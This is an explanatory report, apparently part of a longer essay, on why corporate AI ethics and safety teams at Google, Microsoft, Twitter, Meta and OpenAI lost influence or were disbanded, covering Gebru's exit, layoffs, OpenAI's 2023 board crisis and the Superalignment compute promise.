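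In August 2026 Google decided to move about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported concern inside the company that the team would lose independence and become worse at finding risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions fears about the team's access. It is unclear how many of the 90 came from Croak's organization, but the structure Google set up in 2021 to repair the damage did not last.

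### A position thrown away, or one already lost

One reading is that Gebru gave up a strong position with an ultimatum that gave Google an easy way to get rid of her. Her team had changed several products, and in October 2020 Dean had given her a glowing annual review. When she told him about the paper, he replied that he would learn from reading it. Other Google researchers told Simonite that authors can usually work through managers' objections. On this view, she could have corrected the section on energy, let Google remove the names, and still been at the company when it put language models at the center of its search engine.

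The other reading is that the team had little say over language models to begin with. In September 2020 about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of the technology, and nobody invited the Ethical AI team. Gebru and Mitchell had also noticed that colleagues were leaving them out of other meetings and email threads. The "sensitive topics" review had started in June, according to employees quoted in Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). The review required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as bias in Google's own services.

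The ultimatum came after the exclusion and the tighter review, so it didn't cause either. But Gebru had been confronting colleagues since late 2018, and that may be why nobody invited her team in September. Google said that managers had explained so little about the paper because they feared she would spread their comments around the company. This is fairly good evidence that earlier conflicts had used up goodwill.

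Google's treatment of less confrontational researchers is more useful evidence of whether uncompromising standards cost the team influence. Google asked for changes to at least three other papers in 2020. A draft of one, on systems that recommend content, warned that such systems could promote disinformation and political polarization. The published version says that they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about another paper, which showed that language models can leak personal data and copyrighted text. Nicholas Carlini, one of its authors, complained that company lawyers had changed "dangers" to "risks" and made the authors delete references to Google's technology. Google said it had only corrected inaccurate legal terms.

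None of these authors is known to have threatened to resign, but they still had to soften their warnings. Google was therefore restricting unwelcome research whether or not the researchers were difficult. Mitchell had also tried tactfully to save the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. She told executives that publishing it would help Google argue that it could police itself, but she did not persuade them.

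The first reading better explains why Gebru was gone within a day of her ultimatum, and the second better explains why Google objected to the paper. A calmer response might well have saved her job and the team's ability to fix things like Smart Reply, but it is much less likely to have given the team a say over language models. One employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising.

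The best test would be what more accommodating teams achieved. Two other responsible AI teams attended the September 2020 meeting, and such teams had closer ties to Google's business, which supports the claim that accommodation preserves access. But a product manager led the discussion of ethics, and Simonite mentions no decision that either team changed. If records showed that one of them had delayed or altered a language model, the case for staying on good terms would be much stronger.

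## Ethics teams cut at Microsoft, Twitter and Meta, 2022 to 2023

Between September 2022 and November 2023, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta closed four teams that worked on the ethics of their products. Most had a reputation for helping product groups, and none of their leaders is known to have given executives an ultimatum like Gebru's at Google. If safety teams lose their place because they are strict, these teams should have been fairly secure.

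### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its peak in 2020, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. A separate group, the Office of Responsible AI, wrote Microsoft's principles, and the team helped product designers apply them. The team also invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause. Members said they generally tried to support product development.

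The nearest thing to an objection was the team's 2022 memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written prompts. The team had found that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as "painting", produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. It suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for the name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in several countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

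The team proposed changes to a product, and there is no sign that it tried to stop the launch altogether. It also put the problem in terms an executive would care about, warning of complaints from artists, bad publicity and damage to Microsoft's brand.

The tool launched in October 2022, and a reorganization cut the team to about seven people the same month. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the decision in a recorded meeting. He said the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined because the pressure had not changed. He assured the team that it was "evolving" and that more of the work would happen inside product groups. On March 6, 2023, Microsoft closed the rest of the team during layoffs of 10,000 employees.

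Montgomery did not blame the team's conduct, though a manager who found a team tiresome might not say so. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) describes the same recording as a message that executives did not appreciate calls to slow down, but the passages Platformer quotes mention only the hurry. Microsoft had a commercial reason to hurry. It had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

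### Twitter's machine-learning ethics team

Twitter's team was less deferential than Microsoft's. It tested the company's algorithms for bias and published its findings. Rumman Chowdhury, who had joined when Twitter bought her startup, led the team. According to Gizmodo (2022), it deliberately recruited people who had openly criticized large technology companies.

The Twitter ethics team's best-known project examined the software that cropped photos in users' timelines. Users had complained in 2020 that it favored white faces. Researchers from the team and another Twitter group joined pictures of different people at random and recorded which person the software chose to center. Unbiased software would have chosen each person half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that the software departed from equal treatment by 4% in favor of white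 people over Black people and by 8% in favor of women over men. The company decided that people should choose how to crop their own pictures and began showing photos of standard proportions in full.

The team then paid outsiders to look for more bias in the cropping software and presented the results at a hacking conference. In October 2021 Twitter published its finding that the timeline algorithm amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of the seven countries studied. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* praised this openness but warned that leaders who like such a team's findings one year may cut or reorganize the team the next.

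These results are some evidence against the view that teams lose influence by criticizing their company in public. Chowdhury's team repeatedly embarrassed Twitter, yet the company changed a product that millions of people used. Twitter's executives had agreed to publication, which seems to be the important difference from Google.

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022. About a week later, the company laid off all but one member of its ethics team, team member Kristian Lum wrote at the time. The team's total size is unclear. The Quint reported that Twitter laid off almost 3,700 people in total, and that Musk said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

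Saving money can explain why there were layoffs, but it doesn't fully explain who lost their jobs. Twitter cut about half its staff but nearly all of the ethics team and the entire human rights team, so somebody must have judged their work less necessary than others'. Bove cites a Wired report that the ethics team's members knew Musk intended to eliminate them and rushed to publish months of research before he arrived. Musk had never heard their objections in a meeting, so they can't have lost his goodwill that way, though he may have disliked what they published. Chowdhury, in *I Watched Elon Musk Kill Twitter's Culture From the Inside* (2023), blames "unchecked power in tech".

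### Two teams at Meta

Meta's Responsible Innovation team had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists. Its founder compared it to a family doctor in *Breadth & depth* (Stewart, 2021). Product groups would come to the team early in the design process, perhaps during office hours or for a workshop on possible harms, and it would refer them to specialists in privacy or safety. Separate teams handled the reviews before launch, so most of the people Responsible Innovation advised had chosen to ask for its help.

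Zvika Krieger, who had led Meta's Responsible Innovation team, said it was involved in the decision not to let users of Facebook's dating service filter people by race, according to Sinclair, in *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*. Krieger also said that Mike Schroepfer, Meta's chief technology officer, had particularly supported the team.

Schroepfer announced his departure in 2021, Krieger left in 2022, and Meta disbanded the team that September. The company said it preferred teams that dealt with specific issues to one that covered everything. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reports that Meta had also just posted its first fall in revenue as a public company, and that its shares had lost more than half their value since January. Most of the team's members were expected to find other jobs at Meta.

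Meta's Responsible AI team, a separate group, grew from 30 people to nearly 40 and had shrunk to about 25 by 2023, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider. The team published more than 20 "system cards" explaining how Facebook and Instagram recommend content, and Meta (2023) also lists preventing bias in ad delivery among its responsible AI work. No account describes the team refusing a launch.

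In the summer of 2022, Meta folded its Responsible AI team into its Social Impact team, according to Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'* (2022). Responsible AI's work moved toward legal compliance, which one insider described as making sure that "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Jerome Pesenti, who had run Meta's AI group, called that change reasonable. In November 2023, Meta split the team up. Most members went to the group building generative AI products and the rest to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict. The company said it wanted them closer to its core products.

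The move toward compliance did not protect Meta's team. It should have if Hickson and Hinings were right that departments gain power by coping with uncertainties that trouble others, since lawsuits trouble executives. But other people at Meta could also do compliance work, and the team reportedly had little autonomy from the start, according to ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well*.

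None of the four teams is known to have refused to approve a launch, and none seems to have had the authority to do so. Three of them can cite a product their company changed, if Microsoft's account of the image tool is accurate. Their closures count against the advice to build up goodwill for when it matters. Microsoft's team needed that goodwill when the company began putting OpenAI's models into its products, but the team's years of helpfulness did not even persuade Montgomery to reconsider. The closures don't refute the claim that strict teams lose influence, because a quiet team can be closed for other reasons.

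### Friendly colleagues who have no time

Interviews with people in these jobs help to explain why cooperation achieved so little. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on the lead researcher's interviews with 25 people, 21 working on ethics and four on machine learning more generally. The researchers had approached more than 150 people. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who agreed refused to be recorded.

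Product staff were mostly friendly. One interviewee, whom the paper calls Sam, said that nobody was antagonistic and that teams simply felt pressure to launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and they resisted any suggestion that would delay a release. They also tended to ask for ethics advice after training a model, when a serious change would be expensive. Another interviewee said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

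The second barrier was that ethics work was hard to measure. Companies judged employees by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff had few numbers to show. An intern called James worked on a team that was supposed to show that restricting a harmful part of a platform would cost less money than leaving it alone. The company wanted firm evidence, but he couldn't remember seeing any that was firm enough. Engineers who were willing to test a model for fairness would ask what score it needed, but often there was no agreed answer.

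The result was a subtler form of decoupling than at Lehman Brothers, which ignored its risk limits. The companies that Ali and colleagues studied had real ethics staff, toolkits and reviews, but these were only loosely connected to whether products became less harmful. Such a company can truthfully tell the public that it employs ethics experts.

Since no rule required product teams to listen, ethics workers relied on persuasion. They cultivated allies, found out who had influence on a team and tried not to take up too much of an engineer's time. One woman, called Ayesha, said she was supposed to message engineers but couldn't do it too often. Her experience supports the sidelining argument's premise that goodwill is limited.

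It also suggests a drawback of depending on goodwill that the sidelining argument leaves out. Ethics workers put more effort into teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that did not, so their attention went to places where people were already careful. A director called Siva said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up there. But academics had repeatedly criticized the company's algorithms, including those in Siva's part of the business, for racial bias.

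Without a formal process, individuals also had to decide for themselves to raise an alarm. Sam said that being "very loud" about slowing things down was risky. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his former company, left because he expected to discover a problem just before or after a launch and then have to become a whistleblower without protection. Ali and colleagues found that people from marginalized groups felt this pressure most, and many interviewees mentioned what had happened to Gebru.

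### How a reorganization destroys goodwill

The third barrier was that technology companies often reorganize their teams to keep up with changing projects. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and could not find out what people had tried before he arrived. An ethics worker who has spent a year gaining a product manager's trust has to start again when that manager moves to another division.

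Suppose, as an invented example, that an ethics team wins the trust of two product managers every three months. If it never loses that trust, after three years it has 24 managers who will take its advice. If the company reorganizes at the end of every year and breaks half of these relationships each time, the team has 4 left after the first reorganization, 6 after the second and 7 after the third. It can never have more than 16. If the company reorganizes every six months, the team has about 4 after three years and can never have more than 8.

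The team in this example makes no enemies. Being more agreeable would help it win trust faster, but each reorganization would still wipe out half of what it had gained, because that trust is held by individual people. A rule requiring product managers to get the team's approval before a launch would survive a change of managers, because it applies to whoever holds the job.

The real losses were probably worse than this, because a few senior supporters mattered more than the rest. Meta's Responsible Innovation team lasted about a year after Schroepfer announced his departure. Responsible AI lost Pesenti, and Schroepfer's successor, Andrew Bosworth, oversaw the changes that moved it elsewhere. At Microsoft, the reorganization sent most of the Ethics and Society team to other parts of the company, and those who remained said they were too few to carry out their plans. Meta was also cutting costs,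 so it is hard to say how much any one departure contributed.

A company can also use a reorganization to get rid of a difficult team, because moving critics to other departments avoids the publicity of firing them. The best way to tell whether a reorganization had that purpose is to see who else had to move. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* describes how Meta broke up its central AI organization in 2022 and moved its parts closer to product groups, so the merger of Responsible AI into Social Impact was part of a much larger change.

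### Ethics as a kind of product quality

Ethics workers have adapted to their lack of power by changing how they describe their work. Kate, another of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead told them she was there to help them make a better product. Microsoft's team similarly presented a threat to artists' livelihoods as a threat to the company's brand.

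For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so within the previous three years. These workers made progress when they could connect a problem to regulation or product quality. They had much less success with harms that were speculative or had no obvious connection to either.

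Hickson and Hinings's theory would predict this drift, in which a team keeps its standards but stops examining harms that it can't persuade a product manager to care about. A buggy model that serves some customers badly will get attention, but one that works perfectly and puts illustrators out of work probably won't, unless the illustrators can embarrass the company. This is discouraging for teams concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, because many of those risks are speculative.

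Earlier research had traced the problem to the companies' culture and structure. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied "ethics owners", the employees responsible for ethics inside technology companies. They argued that three common beliefs in Silicon Valley work against these employees: that technology can solve most problems, that talented people can be trusted to make good decisions, and that the market should decide what gets built. An ethics owner who shares these beliefs, or has to speak as if they were true, will find it hard to recommend against building something. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues (2021) focused more on structure and found that nobody was clearly accountable for decisions and that companies chose ethics projects haphazardly, often in reaction to events.

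Like ethics specialists, engineers can struggle to get ethical concerns resolved, even though companies depend on their work. David Gray Widder and colleagues (2023), in *It's About Power*, collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees who worked on software, and found that even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve theirs. Insecure personal circumstances held some back, and their employers' incentives held back others. Training engineers to notice ethical problems would not have helped these people much, because they had already noticed them.

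All these studies rely on what people said about their own work, and someone whose advice a company rejected may overrate it. None followed a set of launches to see which ones changed. But they used different samples and reached similar conclusions about authority, which makes it less likely that a few disgruntled employees account for the results.

### Were these just ordinary layoffs?

The companies had a simpler explanation for the closures. Technology firms laid off more than 300,000 people from 2022 to March 2023, according to Bove, and ethics staff were very likely among them. Michael Bennett, a responsible AI specialist at Northeastern University, told TechTarget that Meta might have wanted its Responsible AI team to contribute more to revenue, or might have reassigned its members for strategic reasons.

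On this view, the ethics work also continued. Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI and told Bove that it had "hundreds" of people working on AI ethics across the company. Meta still had most of the people from its two teams, who now worked alongside its product engineers. A good argument for this arrangement is that the ethics workers in the interviews had their best experiences when they joined a project early.

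The explanation is fairly convincing for Meta and partly convincing for Microsoft, where Montgomery gave speed as the reason for the first and largest cut. It is weakest for Twitter, which singled out particular teams. If it is right, being accommodating does little to protect a team, because a company that needs to save money or move faster will cut people whose work it can do without.

Moving ethics staff into product groups also has drawbacks that headcount doesn't measure. The staff may work for the manager whose launch they are supposed to question, as many of NASA's safety staff did. A central team can compare products and notice that the company now accepts something it rejected two years ago, which is much harder for one person inside one product group.

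Microsoft kept its central office, which wrote rules, and closed Ethics and Society, the team that helped people follow them. Written rules may protect the people responsible for them. They also cost less to keep than a team of 30 and are more useful for reassuring the public. A former member of Ethics and Society said that product staff would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them, so Microsoft may have applied its policy less after the team closed.

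These four teams are also a biased sample, because reporters write about the ethics teams that companies close. Finding out whether cooperation usually fails would require a list of all such teams in, say, 2020, with a record of how each behaved and whether it still existed three years later.

*RAI Advocacy* (Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2025) gives some idea of what responsible AI work looks like when it is spread across a company. It draws on interviews with 22 self-described advocates, 16 of them at one large technology company. Only eight had responsible AI in their job descriptions. Six others trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the remaining eight raised problems as they came up in their ordinary work.

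The advocates had developed 14 strategies for persuading people, such as tying their requests to business goals and presenting responsible AI as something colleagues already did. The researchers describe the work as emotionally draining and often unpaid, and they hope companies will eventually make it routine enough that nobody has to advocate for it. Their sample shows that some ethics work depends on volunteers who could stop at any time without leaving a vacancy. It can't show what share does, because the researchers sought out advocates.

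There is also a little evidence about how visible ethics staff are to the people they are meant to influence. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies and asked about responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. The sample is tiny, but product managers decide whether there is time to fix a problem before a launch, and the other five didn't know whom to ask about one.

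## OpenAI's board and long-term safety teams, 2023 to early 2026

Unlike the ethics teams at Microsoft, Twitter and Meta, which could only advise, OpenAI's board of directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Six months later OpenAI closed Superalignment, a research team to which it had publicly promised computing power at launch.

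### Five days in November

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The board's duty was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI able to do most economically valuable work, benefits humanity. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* lists six directors. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The others were AI safety researcher Helen Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Quora's chief executive, Adam D'Angelo. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in January 2023, but The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* explains that investors had no vote on who ran OpenAI.

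On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman as chief executive and Brockman as chairman. They said little in public beyond that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Brockman quit. Microsoft then announced that it had hired both men to lead a new AI group. Sutskever signed a letter calling for the board to resign and for Altman to return. According to Good Morning America, nearly all of OpenAI's 800 employees signed it.

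By Tuesday night, Altman was set to return. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only D'Angelo kept his seat, as Wade and Bach (2023) noted that week.

### Why legal power was not enough

The directors could choose who ran OpenAI, but they could not make anyone work for that person. The staff supported Altman, and Microsoft supplied money and computing power. Microsoft was also willing to hire OpenAI's employees, so they could follow Altman and continue their work, which would have left the directors in legal control of a company with almost no staff.

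The staff also had money at stake. In the 2026 trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the researcher Joshua Achiam confirmed that his shares were worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). His stake may have been worth much less in 2023, but it would have been worth very little if the company had collapsed. OpenAI's lawyers also used testimony from McCauley and from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer in 2023, to show that the company's leaders thought huge outside investment was necessary. If so, any chief executive the board chose would have needed investors' confidence.

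At least one employee had a safety reason for signing the letter. According to SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, told the jury she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft. She thought Microsoft would be even less devoted to safety.

The board could still have refused to give in. Sutskever testified that executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Few positions in this debate are stricter. Toner's position makes sense if OpenAI was dangerous and its researchers would have scattered after it collapsed. But if they had moved to Microsoft together, they could have built much the same models without a nonprofit board overseeing them.

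The directors also spoke with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger that could have given OpenAI new leaders. The talks quickly collapsed. Sutskever said the other directors supported the idea much more than he did, Toner most of all. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner called part of his account false and denied arranging the call with Anthropic.

Poor preparation made the board's position worse. Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and he kept his written complaints from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Secrecy may have been the only way to hold the vote, but it meant that hundreds of people had to choose a side without seeing any evidence against Altman.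 A board that had shown its evidence and lined up a respected successor might have kept more of the staff, though it would still have needed Microsoft's computers.

### How far safety was the reason

Early reports described a disagreement about safety. Fortune (2023) said that Sutskever and Altman had disagreed over how quickly to commercialize AI products and how to reduce the potential harm from those products.

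The law firm WilmerHale came to a different conclusion after reviewing more than 30,000 documents and conducting dozens of interviews. According to the summary published by OpenAI, the decision followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. The firm found that the board had acted within its powers, although Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had not made a full inquiry, given Altman a chance to respond, or foreseen that the company would become unstable. A committee of the new board had hired WilmerHale. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders can't check the firm's reasoning.

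The directors' testimony mostly supports the finding about trust. Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026) reports that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati says that Altman told different people opposite things. Altman denied being dishonest. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found for him and OpenAI. Musk's suit was about whether they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the board was right to fire Altman.

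Some of the directors' doubts concerned safety. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the release of GPT-4 in India as one of the board's red flags. Microsoft had made a version available there before the companies' joint safety board had approved it. In his memo, Sutskever also accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed that board's review. This accusation is weaker than it looks, because Sutskever got it from Murati and admitted that he did not know whether the review had taken place.

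McCauley told the court that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she also doubted whether the nonprofit board meaningfully oversaw the business. Directors who meet a few times a year learn about safety reviews mainly from executives, so a board that distrusts its chief executive can't oversee safety well. Safety was therefore a real but indirect reason for the vote. No director has described the vote as an attempt to stop a particular model, so the episode is poor evidence about what happens to people with strict safety standards, though it is much better evidence about the limits of formal authority.

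In May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued in an essay that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" could not serve the public without regulation (described in Anderson 2024, *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*).

### A promise of computing power

OpenAI had announced the Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, four months before the firing. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, who headed the company's work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. They gave themselves four years to find a way to control AI much smarter than humans.

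They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, check that they could trust it, and run it on a large scale. Leike said in an interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), that AI researchers would be much easier to add than human ones because you only have to buy more chips. The plan therefore depended on getting enough computing power, or "compute".

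OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised that 20% of the computing power the company had obtained by then would go, over four years, to the problem of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, so the new team had no clear claim to the full amount. Leike told Filan that the compute would go to "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

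The schedule was just as vague. According to a person familiar with the team's work, cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

Because the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023, the promised amount would also become a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute as the company grew. The table shows the share each reading of the promise would have required if total compute had doubled every year, which is a hypothetical growth rate.

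| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Under the most generous reading, the total is four times as large as under either of the others. Under the least generous schedule, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years and still said it was keeping its promise. The four-year period ends in July 2027.

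### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. It had an ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati and others helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

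The refused requests left the team unable to run experiments it wanted to run. This weakens the case for leaving most of the compute until later, which is that a new team, still hiring, could not have used a fifth of the company's compute in its first months. The team did publish one substantial paper, in December 2023, on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one.

Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and commercial staff, and that staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Murati gave safety researchers a senior person who would listen, but she was also responsible for releasing products, and no known rule set how much weight safety should have. Like the ethics teams at Meta, the researchers had depended on one executive's judgment,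 and when Murati left in September 2024 they had to start again with someone else.

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

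Altman and Brockman replied that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They emphasized rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop" over theoretical work about future systems. This is a respectable view of how to do safety research, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had promised the compute ten months earlier. Some of Superalignment's members continued similar projects in other teams.

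The promise of compute was rarely of practical use to the team, though it may have helped with recruitment, since Leike was then trying to attract machine learning experts who had not worked on alignment. It did not specify an amount of chip time, a schedule or a person who could insist on delivery, so every quarter the team had to persuade the same managers who supplied everyone else to give it compute. The board, which included Sutskever, could have held those managers to the promise. But he lost his seat in November 2023, and the new directors began by endorsing Altman's return.

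### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

The Information reported that OpenAI fired two researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team and an ally of Sutskever. The other, Pavel Izmailov, worked on reasoning and had also spent time on safety.

In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security. He said he had removed anything sensitive before sharing it with three outside researchers for comment, and that such sharing was normal practice at OpenAI. He had also written a memo arguing that the company did too little to protect its technology from theft by foreign governments, and had sent it to some board members after a security incident. He said the company then gave him a formal warning and, when it fired him, told him the memo was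 a major reason. He also said a company lawyer had asked him whether the Superalignment team was loyal and what he had been doing during the November crisis.

OpenAI said that raising security concerns, including with the board, had not led to his dismissal, and it disagreed with much of how he described the company. OpenAI blamed the handling of information both in his case and in that of the three researchers it fired in October 2026.

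By his account, he lost his job for going over his managers' heads with the memo. In it he asked for better protection of the company's secrets, which executives might have been expected to want, and which had little to do with his standard for model safety. If he reported the lawyer's questions accurately, they suggest that OpenAI connected the safety team with the attempt to remove Altman.

### Did the vote hurt people who took no part in it?

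Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after November. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April, said the company was increasingly marginalizing people who worked mainly on AGI safety. He also said its communications and lobbying staff had more say over what researchers published. By his count, about 16 of roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained by August 2024.

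Resentment could explain this, because executives who had nearly lost the company might have distrusted everyone who shared the directors' worries. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require any resentment, is that the team lost its advocate. Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman did, and Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute.

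There is also evidence that the trouble began before the November crisis. One of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage had affected the team from the start. Kokotajlo was already concerned about the company's culture and had begun to think about leaving. Superalignment was only four months old in November, so there is little earlier history to compare with. ChatGPT's growth was making chips more valuable to the business, so the team might have had to compete harder for compute in 2024 whatever the board had done.

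The departures are also hard to interpret. Kokotajlo described them as people "individually giving up", but he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both went to Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he had a big new idea better suited to a new company. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of vested shares if they criticized the company. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced this, but the threat gave people a strong reason to leave quietly.

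The failed removal probably did some damage, mainly because the researchers lost Sutskever's support. This is the reverse of the positive radical flank effect, in which an extreme group makes moderates more acceptable. That effect may not have occurred here because the radicals were not separate from the moderates. Sutskever, one of the radicals, led the team that needed the executives' goodwill.

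### Were the safety staff too strict?

Superalignment hardly fits the usual picture of an uncompromising safety team. It did research on future systems and had no role in approving launches. The known disputes were about computing power, so even a more agreeable leader would have had to ask for chips that product teams also wanted. Leike's sharpest public criticism came after he resigned, so it can't have caused the refusals of compute. He may have been demanding in private, but no account describes the team giving executives an ultimatum over compute.

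Miles Brundage's case is a better test of whether accommodating an employer preserves influence. He led AGI Readiness, which studied how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI. When he left in October 2024, after more than six years, he criticized the industry in general and avoided attacking OpenAI. Altman had commented on a draft of his farewell post, and OpenAI offered him funding and early access to its models for his next job. Meyer describes him as a long-serving safety researcher whose responsibilities the company had narrowed over the years as it hired senior policy staff. OpenAI moved his economics group under a new chief economist.

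OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness as Brundage left. Campbell, who had been on the team, told the jury that she could have looked for another job at the company but saw none that involved the work she wanted to do. She estimated that about half the team left OpenAI, according to SarkariForms. Brundage's good relations with the company did not save his team, but they were probably why OpenAI offered to support his research.

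He had complaints of his own, including tighter limits on what he could publish. He also hoped outsiders would take his warnings more seriously once he had left the industry. OpenAI might have kept the team if he had stayed, but a team that depends on its leader staying has little security, even if that leader gets on well with executives.

### The teams that came later

Preparedness has lasted longer. OpenAI created it in late 2023 to test whether its models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI's policy requires such tests before it releases a powerful model, so product teams have to deal with Preparedness as they never had to with Superalignment. It also does the kind of work that Altman and Brockman said they valued. Its survival suggests that being useful for launches protects a team better than being agreeable does, although a team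 that exists partly to clear launches is also the most exposed to pressure to approve them.

The preparedness team's leaders have changed often. OpenAI moved the first head, Aleksander Madry, to other research in July 2024, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng took over. Weng left the company that November, and by mid-2025 Candela was in charge of recruiting. In December 2025 Altman publicly advertised for a new head of preparedness. He hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 and said he would "sleep better tonight", according to TechCrunch. None of these moves is known to have followed a refusal to approve a model, but with each one the team lost whatever relationships the previous leader had built.

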